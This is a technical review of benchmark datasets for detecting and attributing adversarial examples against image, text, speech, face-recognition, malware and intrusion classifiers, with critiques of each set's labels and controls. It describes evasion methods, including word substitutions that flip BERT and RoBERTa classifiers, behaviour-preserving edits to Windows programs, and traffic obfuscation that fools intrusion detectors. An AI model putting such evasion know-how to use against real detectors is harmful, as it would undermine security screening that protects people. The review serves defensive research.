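Ambati and colleagues built a larger collection, the Adversarial Identification Dataset (AID), from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They ran 13 attacks on three models, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. For each of the 39 pairs of attack and model, they made 4,000 training images and 800 test images, for a total of 187,200 (156,000 for training and 31,200 for testing). The training and test images came from separate photographs. Epsilon varied from 1 to 16 for L-infinity attacks and from 1 to 10 for L2 attacks.

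Like REDRL, their method reconstructs the clean photograph, subtracts it, and uses both the difference and the attacked image to name the attack. It was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the best ordinary image classifier they tried. Stronger attacks were easier to identify. For FGSM, accuracy rose from 74.9% at an epsilon of 2 to 94.5% at 16.

The next table shows what happened when they trained on attacks against one victim and tested on attacks against another:

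| Victim in training | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DenseNet-121 | Tested on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 70.0% | 69.9% | 73.1% |

Within each column, changing the victim used in training lowers the result by 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points. This small loss is good evidence that the attacks leave traces that depend little on the victim. Estimating the perturbation seems to help keep the loss small. A DenseNet-121 that worked directly on the images, and had trained only on attacks against another DenseNet-121, fell from 73.7% to 55.8% on attacks against ResNet-50 and 53.8% on attacks against Inception-v3.

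AID's labels need careful interpretation, since four of its 13 "attacks" are additive Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and contrast reduction. The dataset counts these as attacks because the attacker can query the classifier while adjusting the distortion, but a poor camera may produce the same distortion. Detection tests that use noisy images as controls, by contrast, label random noise as non-adversarial.

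Ambati and colleagues report scores close to 100% for recognising these four distortions, which make up 57,600 of the images. If the network got all of those images right, its accuracy on the other nine attacks would average about 71%. It most often confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner, which all make small changes fitted to the individual image.

The dataset has no clean class, and some of its attacks succeeded as little as 65% of the time. Examples are therefore labelled with an attack even when it failed, as in REDRL's patch images.

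Ambati and colleagues also grouped the attacks into families and reported 84.7% accuracy in identifying the family. But they assign some attacks to different families in their text and in their table of attacks. They classify both kinds of noise and the blur as decision-based in the text but as gradient-based in the table, even though the table also lists them as black-box attacks.

| Family | Attacks according to the text | Attacks according to the table |
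|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 6 | 9 |
| Decision-based | 5 | 2 |
| Universal (one perturbation for many images) | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy from always answering "gradient-based" | 46.2% | 69.2% |

The text is surely right, because adding noise or blur requires no gradient. It is unclear which grouping produced the 84.7%, and the result is much less impressive if it was the table's grouping. The figure is also surprisingly low under either grouping. Identifying the attack correctly also identifies its family, so the attack classifier alone would get at least 80.1% of families right. It should do considerably better, since many of its errors confused one gradient-based attack with another.

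For attacks absent from training, accuracy at identifying the attack family was 57.2%. Chance would be 33% with three equally common families, but the right comparison depends on which attacks Ambati and colleagues held out. If most were gradient-based, always answering "gradient-based" might have done as well. They acknowledge that unseen attacks remain difficult, and an attacker with a new method would present this problem.

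### Inferring the victim classifier

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to recover the victim model's design from adversarial examples, a task they call model parsing. (This is a different Yao from the one behind the automated attacks.) They presented the paper at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

They trained 135 victim classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of five architectures, three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity. Kernel size is the width of the small filters that scan the image, the activation function is the rule each unit applies to its input, and sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. They then attacked the 10,000 test images with seven methods, three of them under both the L2 and L-infinity norms, which gives ten variants. At a single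 attack strength, these variants produce 13.5 million adversarial images across all the classifiers.

The table below covers only victims with the ResNet-9 architecture. A small network had to identify each of the other three properties, and chance accuracy is 33% for each. The network was trained and tested on the same attack each time.

| Attack | From the image alone | With the estimated perturbation | With the true perturbation |
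|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from scores | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 39% | 44% | 44% |

The results are explained by how much each attack uses the victim model. FGSM and PGD follow the model's gradient at every step, so their perturbations contain a lot of information about it. Square Attack uses the model only to decide which of its random squares to keep, so even the true perturbation reveals little about the model, and better estimates of the perturbation would not help.

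These percentages are averages over separate properties, and identifying the whole design is harder. When the victims included all five architectures, the network, using estimated perturbations, identified the architecture correctly for 85% of PGD images at 8/255 and all four properties for 46%.

Training on one attack and testing on another worked best within groups of similar attacks. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack formed one group under L-infinity, and Carlini-Wagner and the L2 versions of PGD and AutoAttack formed another. The two attacks that estimate gradients from scores formed a third. Training on four different attacks improved results on every unseen attack except Square Attack. But accuracy fell quickly when the victim's architecture was missing from the training data.

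The parser may also have scored highly because its training and test images came from attacks on the same 135 trained networks. It may have learned to recognise individual networks by quirks in their gradients, rather than by properties shared by all networks of the same design. Testing the parser on attacks against freshly trained copies of the same designs would show which it had learned. The same doubt applies to the MITRE and Goebel studies, where a label such as "VGG16" may refer to a single set of weights.

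The victim in these labels is the model that the attack was computed on, which may not be the one it was meant to fool. If an attacker computes the attack on a substitute model, model parsing would identify the substitute, which Yao and colleagues see as a use for the method. However, an attacker using a substitute would want attacks that transfer easily to other models, and Yao and colleagues found that attacks that transferred easily between two models were harder to trace to the right one.

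### From a tool to a person

Researchers made all the attacks in these datasets, and the labels don't identify individual attackers. The datasets support claims such as "this image resembles the output of PGD against a ResNet-50". Such a claim does little to identify an attacker, because anyone can download PGD and a trained ResNet-50. DARPA's *RED* cautiously describes the recovered tools as information that "may aid in identifying" the adversary.

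A made-up case shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose two suspects are equally likely, and one uses PGD in 60% of attacks and the other in 40%. If investigators knew that an image came from PGD, the probability that the first suspect made it would rise from 50% to 60%. If they relied instead on a network that recognises 80% of PGD images and mislabels 5% of other images as PGD, a PGD label would raise the probability to 59%, so improving the network would hardly help. Investigators lack reliable information about who uses which tools, and whether anyone else could have made the image.

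An attacker might also disguise which tool they used. An attribution network is a classifier, so someone with access to it could try to alter an image until the network attributes it to a different attack. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* raises this possibility for victim classifiers, and Nicholson notes that the 17-class experiments include no attacks designed to evade attribution. A wrong attribution could be worse than none if it led investigators to suspect an innocent group known to use the misidentified tool.

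Linking incidents may be more realistic than naming a culprit. If two images sent months apart seem to come from the same unusual modification of PGD, computed on the same private model, one group may have made both. To test whether a network can make such links, researchers would need pairs of images labelled by whether they came from the same set-up, including set-ups missing from the training data. In the tests described here, the network instead chooses from a fixed list of known attacks or victims.

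## Test sets for text, speech and physical objects

Every pixel in a digital photograph can change by one unit out of 255 without anyone noticing. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest possible change is a different character, and a single new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Speech can change by tiny amounts, but an attacker who must play it through a loudspeaker loses control over what reaches the microphone. Printed patches are plainly visible. In these cases, limiting the size of the perturbation is a weaker guarantee that the true label still applies than it is for digital photographs, so people who build test sets need another way to check the label.

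### TCAB, a collection of attacked texts

For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1,504,607 successful attacks on English text classifiers. They trained three standard language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on each of six datasets, three labelled for sentiment and three for abuse. They then attacked test texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. In the abuse datasets they attacked only the toxic texts, since trolls have more reason to disguise an insult than to make a harmless comment look offensive.

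They used twelve attack programs, including two versions of TextBugger from different software libraries. Each program could query the classifier up to 500 times per text. Some change characters and others swap whole words. In one example, a classifier correctly labels "the acting is amateurish" as negative. One attack changes the last word to "amateirish", DeepWordBug changes it to "aateurish", and IGA replaces it with "enthusiastic". The classifier labels all three versions positive.

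Asthana and colleagues kept every attack that changed the classifier's answer and added unaltered texts as the clean class. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all versions of each source text in the same set.

The number of examples varies widely by attack. On SST-2, a set of short movie reviews, DeepWordBug contributed about 74,100 examples and FasterGenetic about 1,800. IGA never succeeded on IMDB or Wikipedia, perhaps because it works poorly on very long texts.

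The best baseline combines a fine-tuned BERT with measurements of the text's surface (such as its length and unusual characters), its phrasing, and the victim classifier's outputs and gradients. On average, it was 91.7% accurate at telling attacked texts from clean ones (chance is 50%) and 66.7% accurate at naming the attack (chance is 8.3%). The table shows the best baseline results for attacks on RoBERTa and the share of attacked texts that human raters judged to have kept their original label.

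| Source | Texts in the source | Original label preserved | Detection accuracy | Accuracy at naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about climate change | 62,356 | 48.3% | 91.8% | 80.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 50,000 | 52.4% | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 68,221 | 50.7% | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 159,686 | 81.2% | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase comments | 24,783 | 80.7% | 93.3% | 64.0% |
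| Civil Comments, from news sites | 1,804,874 | 81.3% | 90.5% | 64.2% |

The baseline was trained and tested on the same attacks. If its errors were evenly divided between clean and attacked texts, it would wrongly flag about 8% of ordinary comments.

The clean class contains no texts with random typing errors or harmless rewordings, though both are common in ordinary writing. Adding such texts would help show whether the baseline recognises attacks or only odd spelling.

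### When an attack changes the true label

Asthana and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 5,581 of the attacked texts. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity. They counted a label as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label or, for neutral tweets, exactly 3. By this standard, 67.6% of the texts kept their label.

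That sample drew on most of the sources about equally, but roughly three quarters of TCAB's examples are sentiment texts. Weighting the ratings by the number of successful attacks from each source lowers the share of examples that keep their original label to about 57%, which would mean that some 640,000 of the 1.5 million examples no longer have it.

Those texts may not be adversarial examples. The attack has produced a new review, "The acting is enthusiastic", which the classifier correctly labels positive. IGA chooses replacements that are close to the original word in a map of word usage, where opposites are often close together because people use them in similar sentences.

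In TCAB, flagging the new review counts as a correct detection, but in use the detector would be rejecting a text that the classifier had labelled correctly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacked sentiment texts, 500 of which kept their true label, and a detector flags 900 of the 1,000. Its detection rate on the 500 genuine adversarial examples could be between 80% and 100%.

Some of the apparent label changes probably come from how raters responded to the text, not from changes in its meaning. In the film-review datasets, a median rating of exactly 3 counts as a lost label, although a rater who finds a garbled sentence unclear has not judged it to mean the opposite. The share of labels preserved also varied little between attacks, from 61.1% to 73.9%, even though several attacks only alter spelling and should rarely change the meaning.

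Asthana and colleagues do not describe any ratings of the original texts, which would have shown how often the raters disagree with the labels on unaltered text. If they disagreed on 20% of unaltered reviews, the attacks would account for only about 30 of the 50 percentage points lost. Abusive text may survive alteration better because readers can still recognise a misspelt insult.

### A smaller text benchmark

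Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four attacks on four classifiers. The texts came from IMDB, SST-2, Yelp restaurant reviews and AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic. They stored the results because the attacks are slow. One took up to 44 hours to make 5,000 examples from IMDB.

Their software offers two ways to choose the clean texts. A researcher can draw clean and attacked texts from different sources, in any proportion, or use a clean set that contains the originals of the attacked texts and the texts that the classifier gets wrong. In the second case, the proportion depends on the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

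Yoo and colleagues used software instead of human raters to check that the attacks preserved the text's meaning. The TextFooler attack accepts a new sentence only if a language model's numerical summaries of the original and new versions are similar enough. A stricter version, TF-adjusted, found only about 80 successful attacks among 1,700 SST-2 texts, or less than 5%. In TCAB, ordinary TextFooler succeeded on 94% of its SST-2 attempts. The two studies differ in other ways, but the large gap suggests that many of TextFooler's successes depend on word replacements that a stricter check would reject.

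Their own detector, RDE, needs no attacked texts for training. It works much like the Mahalanobis detector, but ignores outliers when it learns what is typical of each class. They compared it with FGWS, which looks for rare words. These are the detection rates for attacks on BERT at a 10% false positive rate:

| Attack | IMDB: RDE | IMDB: FGWS | SST-2: RDE | SST-2: FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 84.6% | 66.1% | 60.8% |
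| PWWS | 87.8% | 88.2% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| BAE | 93.8% | 62.1% | 48.0% | 34.7% |
| TF-adjusted | 98.8% | 72.6% | too few examples | too few examples |

Yoo and colleagues suspect that SST-2 texts are harder than IMDB reviews because they are shorter, with a median of 16 words compared with 161. Their false positive rate is 10%, whereas Carlini and Wagner had recommended 1%. Yoo and colleagues expect later work to adopt a stricter standard.

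Yoo and colleagues also tried attacks that kept altering the text after the classifier's answer had changed, to make its internal outputs look more typical of the wrong class. On IMDB with RoBERTa, RDE's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.929, while FGWS did slightly better. A stronger version of the attack evaded RDE but damaged the grammar and meaning. They concluded that people could spot these texts, but they had measured the damage with software.

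### Speech through loudspeakers

A speaker verification system compares a new recording with an earlier one from the genuine user and accepts the speaker if the voices are similar enough. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvSV 2.0, a set of 629,735 clips, lasting about 800 hours in total, made to get the wrong person accepted.

Each attack started with two audiobook clips by different speakers, each about four seconds long. PGD altered one clip until a verification network accepted it as the other speaker. The victim networks were ECAPA, RawNet, ResNet and XVector, attacked singly and in groups of three. Each audio sample could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

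This produced 45,352 digital clips. Wang's group then played the clips through three loudspeakers, priced at about $50, $90 and $300, and recorded them on three phones costing $310 to $900. They worked in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, so the dataset does not cover background noise or longer distances. They made the remaining attacks using a neural network that imitates the loudspeaker and phone, then replayed and recorded those too.

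| Victim network | Attack computed on | Success before replay | Success after replay | After replay, with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet | the other three | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | the other three | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

RawNet works directly on the sound wave, while ECAPA first converts it into a summary of its frequencies. Wang and colleagues think replay distorts this summary less than it distorts the wave. For attacks computed on RawNet without the simulator, success after replay also varied with the equipment, from 21.6% to 48.3% across the nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

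AdvSV 2.0 labels clips "adversarial" whether or not the attack succeeded. The attack program returns its last attempt even if the network never accepted it, and a clip stays in the set even if replaying it undoes the attack. About two thirds of the replayed clips in the first row of the table no longer fooled RawNet.

Wang's group calls the perturbations imperceptible but reports no listening test. If a quiet passage has a typical amplitude of 0.1, noise at 0.01 is 20 decibels softer, so a listener could probably hear it as a hiss. The perturbation limit also applies before replay, so it does not control how the final recording sounds.

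Their best detector, CODA-OCC, learns from clean speech alone and flags anything that differs too much from it. Its AUROC was 0.95 and its equal error rate was 11.2%, meaning that at one threshold it missed about 11% of attacks and flagged about 11% of clean clips. An earlier method, which tries to remove the perturbation and checks whether the verification score changes, had an equal error rate of 19.8%. But CODA-OCC's false positive rate depended heavily on the recordings. It was 2.6% for audiobook clips and 19.9% for clips from VoxCeleb2, a noisier collection taken from YouTube.

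A detector could also have achieved these results by recognising the sound of a loudspeaker rather than an adversarial perturbation. More than nine in ten of the attacked test clips had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the clean clips came straight from the two speech collections. Such a detector would still be useful to a bank that wants to reject all replayed speech. Testing it on clean clips replayed through the same equipment would have shown whether it was detecting the perturbation or the replay.

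### Photographs of printed patches

The patch tests described earlier used digital patches pasted onto existing photographs. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches on card, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. Each photograph contains one patch, about 10 inches wide. The patches target object-detection networks, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. For example, a patch designed for "person" is meant to make the network detect a person where there is only a piece of card.

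The designs cover ten target objects, two shapes and three networks. The labels record the target object, shape and network, along with the patch's outline, whether the card was bent, and the viewing angle. Three people judged the viewing angle in each photograph, and all three agreed on about 70% of the photographs.

Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network reported an object in a box that overlapped the patch and was not much larger than it. For comparison, they also pasted the patches digitally into other photographs. These are the success rates against the network that each patch was designed for:

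| Network | Target object: pasted | Target object: printed | Any object: pasted | Any object: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing is only part of the reason for the drop. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones usually covered about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the printed ones caused a detection of the target object more often (15%) than the pasted ones (7%).

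The "any object" columns are hard to interpret without photographs of harmless cards for comparison. The networks often classified round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as books or televisions, and they might do the same with any colourful card. Some patches also contain recognisable pictures of their target, such as apple-like shapes, so a person might partly accept the network's label.

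Braunegg and colleagues trained another object-detection network to find the patches, using ordinary photographs with adversarial patches pasted in. On APRICOT it found 98.1% of the printed patches, with an average precision of 0.943 (a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds). A second version, trained with patches of random noise instead, found 97.9%, with an average precision of 0.936.

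Both networks had also learned to recognise everyday objects. Without that training, the adversarial patches helped much more, giving an average precision of 0.739 against 0.478 for noise. But the best results did not require knowing what an adversarial patch looks like. The false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects, which suggests the detector would also flag many posters and stickers.

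Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made a larger set, *ImageNet-Patch*, with less work because they didn't use a camera. They designed ten patches to work on three older networks at once, then pasted each onto the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs at random positions and angles, giving 50,000 images. Each patch is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph and covers about 5% of the area.

They tested 127 classifiers and gave detailed results for 15 of them. The patches made the three networks used to design them predict the target class on 26% to 61% of images. The rate was 2% to 11% for three other ordinary networks and less than 1% for three adversarially trained ones.

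Accuracy can fall even when the attack misses its target. On MobileNet, one of the ordinary networks, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but only 1.7% of images received the target label. Some of the other errors may have occurred simply because the patch covered part of the object. Pintor and colleagues also tried random patches, which are a suitable control for this effect, and found that accuracy followed clean accuracy more closely with random patches than with adversarial ones. They do not report checking whether a person could still name the object.

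A researcher testing a detector on these images would first have to run the victim classifier on all 50,000 and keep those that fool it. Pintor and colleagues describe the set as a quick first test that is less accurate than attacking each classifier directly.

### Faces, photographs of faces and masks

A face-recognition system may have to reject printed photographs, videos replayed on a screen, masks, and images altered by software after capture. Of these, only images with adversarial perturbations fit the definition of an adversarial example used here, but some datasets test a single detector on all of them.

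In *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced UniAttackData, which covers 1,800 people from three ethnic groups. It contains live videos, printed photographs and replayed videos of these people, plus the output of six deepfake programs and six adversarial attacks. Earlier collections had merged datasets of different people, so a detector could learn which people appeared in which kind of attack. Fang, Liu and colleagues reported a total of 29,706 videos. In *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported 28,706, which matches their breakdown of 1,800 live, 5,400 physical-attack and 21,506 digital-attack videos.

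The main score is the average of the share of attacks that the detector misses and the share of live faces that it rejects. Fang and colleagues reported 0.52% for their own detector and 1.35% for an ordinary ResNet-50 when training covered every kind of attack. When the detectors were trained only on physical attacks and tested only on digital ones, or the reverse, the averages rose to 22.4% for their detector and 34.6% for the ResNet-50.

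Thirteen teams reached the final of a 2024 competition on the dataset. The winners had an average error of 2.3%, missing 0.9% of attacks and rejecting 3.8% of live faces. The fifth-placed team missed only 0.3% of attacks but rejected 34% of live faces.

The winners had prepared for the attacks missing from their training data. For the test on physical attacks, they added artificial moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when a camera films a screen, so their detectors had trained on imitations of replayed videos, though not on real ones. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but the test results show little about how it would handle an attack that nobody had anticipated.

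*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents UniAttackData+, which has 697,347 videos of 2,875 people. It adds transparent, plaster and resin masks to UniAttackData, which has none. It covers 14 physical and 40 digital attacks, 16 of them adversarial. Each video has coarse and fine labels, such as "digital", "adversarial" and the name of the method.

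The paper presents all 54 attacks as covering every person, but its own counts for the physical attacks do not fit this:

| Source of the faces | People | Physical attack videos | Videos per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-SURF | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| CeFA | 1,800 | 9,000 | 5 |
| HiFiMask | 75 | 40,950 | 546 |

The masks apparently all come from the 75 people in HiFiMask. A network that classifies physical attacks by type could therefore do well by recognising the lighting or camera of the source dataset. Liu and colleagues criticise this kind of shortcut in earlier collections.

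Both datasets are still in use. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) uses 26,911 samples from UniAttackData+. *UniShield* (2026) uses the older set and describes it as the largest public one, although UniAttackData+ has about 24 times as many videos.

The descriptions of the two datasets don't name a victim classifier for the adversarial faces or give success rates, so readers can't tell whether the faces fooled a classifier. In UniAttackData, five of the six adversarial methods have exactly 1,800 videos, one per person, which suggests that nobody removed the failed attacks. As in some of the image sets, the label records only which program made the example.

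### Checking the attack and the true label

The datasets differ in how far they check that an attack fooled the classifier and that the original label still holds.

| Dataset | Evidence that the attack worked | Evidence that the original label still holds |
|---|---|---|
| TCAB | keeps only texts that changed the classifier's answer | human ratings of 5,581 examples |
| Yoo and colleagues | same rule in the main tests | automatic limits on similarity |
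| AdvSV 2.0 | success rates, with failures left in | a limit on the change to the sound wave |
| APRICOT | false objects found at the patch | a known piece of card, with its outline marked by people |
| ImageNet-Patch | success rates for each classifier | none reported |
| UniAttackData and UniAttackData+ | none reported for the adversarial faces | live or fake, known from how each video was made |

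A speech test set would need listeners to judge whether each altered clip still sounds like the original speaker and whether they can hear anything wrong with it. A clip that sounds like the speaker but has audible flaws would still fool the machine, though it might alert a bank employee listening to the call.

For text, detection rates could already be reported on only the TCAB examples that kept their label according to the ratings, which would remove most of the doubt about changed meanings. There are about 3,770 of these, more than many image tests use. They would be enough for an overall detection rate but not for detailed comparisons, since they average fewer than 20 for each combination of attack, classifier and source.

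## Datasets for malware, network traffic and synthetic-image detection

Attackers may alter programs or network traffic to fool the classifiers that screen them, such as the one Gmail uses on attachments. The attack fails unless the altered program still runs, or the altered traffic still reaches its target and does damage. Image test sets avoid this problem because any grid of permitted pixel values is a valid image.

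### Inputs that cannot exist

Most learned classifiers for network traffic take as input a list of numbers, called features, that software computes for each connection, or flow. These include measurements such as how many packets the flow contained and how long it lasted. A researcher can run FGSM on that list and change every number freely, but a real attacker can change the features only by changing the packets.

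Suppose a malicious flow consists of ten packets of 600 bytes each:

| Feature | Original | Numbers changed freely | Two 60-byte packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,120 |
| Average packet size | 600 | 560 | 510 |
| Protocol number (6 means TCP) | 6 | 6.2 | 6 |

No flow can have the values in the third column. A flow cannot contain 9.6 packets, protocol 6.2 does not exist, and 9.6 packets of 560 bytes make 5,376 bytes, not 6,300. The last column describes a flow that an attacker could send, provided the target ignores the extra packets. Its average packet size fell by 90 bytes, compared with 40 in the impossible flow. A 50-byte limit on changes to average packet size would allow the impossible flow and exclude the possible one.

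elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list more constraints. Some features describe the target's replies, which the attacker does not control. A flow cannot last longer while the gaps between packets shrink in both directions. Changing a length field in a packet header can make the receiving computer discard the packet, and changing the contents can disarm the attack. Most research on fooling intrusion classifiers nevertheless alters the features and never builds the packets.

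### Malware

DREBIN, an Android dataset released in 2014, contains 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 harmless ones. It describes each app by about 545,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN to try their statistical test and extra class on malware.

Adding a feature to an app is usually safe, since an app can request a permission it never uses, but removing one may break the app. Attacks on Android classifiers therefore tend to add permissions and calls to system functions, and the size of the perturbation is the number added. But a test that only switches on features in DREBIN's records produces a list of features, so someone still has to build a matching app and check that it works.

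Windows programs are more fragile. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, warn that a single misplaced byte will probably corrupt the whole file. They replace the usual formula, in which the attacker adds a perturbation to the input, with a more general one:

maximise L(h(x; δ), y; θ) while g(δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the program, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss. The function h edits the program without changing its behaviour, δ controls which edits it makes, and g measures the size of the edits. For images, h would add δ to the pixels.

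Because of how Windows loads programs, an attacker can make several kinds of edits without breaking them. Each file begins with a header for the obsolete DOS system, and Windows uses only two small pieces of it, so an attacker can overwrite the rest. An attacker can also append bytes to the end of the file, fill the unused gaps between its sections, or insert a new section. One method that Demetrio and colleagues describe fills this space with material that a search algorithm selects from harmless programs.

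These edits preserve the program's behaviour by design. An older method trains a software agent to choose edits by trial and error. Those edits sometimes break the program, so users must run each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no harm, to check that it still works.

Levenshtein distance is the usual measure of the size of these edits. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into the other. It is a poor guide to whether the program still works, because appending 10,000 bytes gives a distance of 10,000 but may not affect how the program runs, and replacing a single byte may stop the program from starting.

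Newer malware collections are much larger than DREBIN. EMBER (2018) covers 1.1 million Windows programs, and SOREL-20M (2020) covers about 20 million. Neither is an adversarial dataset, and it is hard to build one from either. EMBER supplies features instead of the programs, and the malware in SOREL-20M is disabled, so researchers cannot simply run an altered copy to check that it still works. EMBER2024 includes evasive malicious files, which antivirus products missed at first, but their label does not show that anyone altered them to fool a particular classifier.

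A malware test set would also need an equivalent of the noisy control. Installers and other harmless programs often carry extra data at the end of the file, so a detector that flags appended bytes would raise false alarms. Testing the detector on harmless programs with random bytes in the same places would show how many false alarms it raises.

The age of the samples can also distort results. DREBIN's malware dates from 2010 to 2012, and a detector trained on those apps might flag a current app merely because it is unfamiliar. Shuffling the apps before splitting them into training and test sets causes a different error, because the detector trains on some apps that are newer than those it is tested on, which no defender can do. If the clean programs are newer than the malware used to make the adversarial ones, a detector can score well by telling old programs from new ones.

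### Attacks recorded as they happened

The ASNM datasets come closest to meeting the condition that the attack must still work. In the journal version, *ASNM Datasets*, Homoliak, Malinka and Hanacek (2020) describe three sets of network connections, each summarised by up to 194 features that do not depend on packet contents. For the two later sets, they broke into deliberately vulnerable machines on a virtual network and disguised the traffic during the attack. This disguise, which they call obfuscation, therefore changed real packets before software computed the features.

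An earlier version, by Homoliak and Hanacek (2019), in *ASNM Datasets*, gives these counts:

| Traffic from | Legitimate connections | Plain attacks | Obfuscated attacks | How the obfuscation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,727 | 44 | 0 | none |
| 2015 | 177 | 130 | 87 | wraps the attack in ordinary web traffic |
| 2018 | 10,805 | 162 | 478 | delays, drops, damages, duplicates, reorders or splits packets |

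The 2009 set comes from a cyber-defence competition and is useful only as a source of ordinary attacks. For the 2018 set, the researchers' software kept the recordings after the attack had succeeded. Once inside a machine, the simulated attackers typically ran about ten commands, such as those for listing folders and opening files.

The obfuscated attacks fooled many classifiers that had trained only on plain attacks and legitimate traffic. On the 2015 set, a simple statistical classifier called naive Bayes recognised 31 of the 87. These are the results for 2018:

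| Classifier | Plain attacks recognised | Obfuscated attacks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.2% | 52.3% |
| Decision tree | 95.7% | 36.6% |
| Support vector machine | 82.7% | 15.9% |

By these figures, about 228 of the 478 obfuscated attacks from 2018 are adversarial examples for naive Bayes, and about 402 are for the support vector machine, which also missed more of the plain attacks. The ranking also depends on the obfuscation method. In the journal version's repeated tests, naive Bayes was the classifier most affected by web tunnelling in the 2015 set and least affected by the packet changes in the 2018 set.

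Training on obfuscated attacks helped a great deal. On the 2015 set, naive Bayes then recognised 216 of the 217 attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 177 legitimate connections. But the researchers had run each attack under four network conditions and split the connections randomly into training and test sets, so near-copies of the same attack could be in both. The result therefore does not show how well the classifier would detect a type of obfuscation that was not in its training data.

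The two later sets also label attacks as plain or obfuscated, which a separate attack detector could use. The 2018 set records which of 17 settings produced each obfuscated attack, so it can also serve as a small attack-attribution set, with about 28 examples per setting on average. It also includes 2,361 legitimate connections that went through the same obfuscations and can serve roughly as noisy controls. Of these, 2,252 come from attempts to guess passwords. Homoliak and colleagues labelled them legitimate because each one looks like an ordinary failed login, but a security team might prefer to flag them.

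Most of the clean traffic came from a real campus network, while the attacks came from a laboratory, so a classifier could learn to tell the two networks apart instead of recognizing attacks. The researchers removed the most obvious clues, including addresses and port numbers, from their own tests. They also discarded campus traffic that had set off Snort or Suricata, two programs that detect known attack patterns. This kept real attacks out of the clean class, but it probably also removed the unusual but harmless traffic most likely to cause false alarms.

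The attacks are older than the recordings, and the newest vulnerability in the 2018 set dates from 2009 because software makers withdraw versions with known security flaws. Homoliak and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the attacks' age matters little for classifiers that never read packet contents, since attacks of the same kind produce similar traffic patterns regardless of age.

### Traffic altered as numbers

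MANDA, a detector of adversarial traffic, shows the more common approach. It flags a flow when the classifier's label differs from the kind of traffic the flow most resembles. Its tests altered the features of records in NSL-KDD, a set of about 150,000 connection records. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 dataset in which more than three quarters of the entries were duplicates, and both datasets are based on traffic from a 1998 simulation. *MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks on intrusion classifiers succeeded up to 95% of the time. (This is a different Wang from the ones behind the attack-family study and AdvSV 2.0.)

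In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) try to defeat such detectors. They first look for features that depend little on the others, so that changing them is less likely to produce a contradictory flow. They then use a diffusion model, which can generate pictures from noise, to make changes that resemble natural variation in the data. Compared with standard attacks, theirs lowered MANDA's AUROC by 0.267. (Their abstract gives this figure as a minimum, but their list of contributions gives it as a maximum.) The AUROC of Feinman's density and uncertainty detector fell by up to 0.534. Even from a perfect 1.0, a drop that large would leave the detector at 0.466, slightly worse than chance.

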